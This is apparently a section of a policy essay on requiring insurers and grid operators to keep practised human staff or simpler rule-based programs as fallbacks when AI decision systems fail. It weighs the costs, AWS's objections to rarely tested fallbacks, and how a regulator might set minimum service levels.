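### Whether people can be the backup

The best reason to write such a requirement now is that many insurers still employ people who know how to handle claims, and who can keep practising and train others. Once they have gone, the insurer would have to recruit 420 beginners with nobody to teach them. Much of the draft is also familiar to regulators. Australian insurers must already set a minimum level of service and have access to the people needed to provide it. In voluntary guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators of critical infrastructure to make sure that AI-enabled processes can revert to traditional automation or manual control, and to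 plan how they would bypass or replace the AI.

The cost also looks modest. At 50,000 euros a year for each full-time job, the monthly practice would cost about 1 million euros a year, or one cent per decision. This assumes the insurer already has 420 employees whose other work can wait. A company that has automated almost everything may have only 50 employees. If it had to employ all 420 people just for the fallback, the cost would be 21 million euros a year, or 20 cents per decision. Several insurers could share a reserve of trained people, but a fault in a widely used model might force them all to call on it in the same week.

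Opponents can reply that manual fallback is already unworkable in many services and soon will be in most. A person who takes two minutes to check a card payment for fraud is too slow for a customer waiting at a till. A dispatch program that sets the output of 500 generators and batteries every five minutes makes 6,000 decisions an hour. At 30 decisions an hour each, 200 people could match that number, but they would also have to coordinate, because the right output for each unit depends on all the others. People who decide claims only one day a month may also make more mistakes under pressure than a simple program would.

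AWS objects from experience that a rarely used fallback is hard to test, may contain defects that nobody discovers for years, and can make an outage worse, as Amazon's did. The company therefore almost never uses fallbacks and usually prefers to make the main system more reliable instead.

On this view, the better backup is diverse automation. For claims, an ordinary program with written rules could pay valid claims below a certain amount and set the rest aside. For dispatch, a program could use the cheapest power stations first, within the limits of the transmission lines. Such programs work at full speed, and they can run every day alongside the AI so that engineers can compare the results. Precedents include reactors whose safety analysis does not rely on human action, and run-time assurance, where a simple controller takes over from a complex one.

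AWS's objection applies to fallbacks that nobody exercises. Where a fallback is essential, AWS advises running it in production as often as possible. The draft does this by having people decide some claims every month. AWS also accepts that an airport needs a plan for writing flights on whiteboards when its display boards fail, even though whiteboards are hard to read and keep up to date.

Diverse automation is still the better choice for large volumes and for anything that must happen within minutes. But someone has to revise its rules whenever the insurer changes a policy, and if the AI writes those revisions, the same misunderstanding can enter both systems. Written rules also work poorly in a new kind of disaster, which a few experienced people could handle. If the rules program handled 20 of the 25 percentage points in the minimum service, people would have to decide only the other five,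 or 600 claims an hour. That would take 20 people at work and 84 on the roster, which is realistic for many more companies.

A regulator could therefore set the minimum service and the degree of independence, let each company choose its mix of people and programs, and require each to keep a small group of practised staff. In grid dispatch, the simpler program would have to do nearly all the work. The staff would telephone the largest power stations, as grid operators already do when they lose automatic control.
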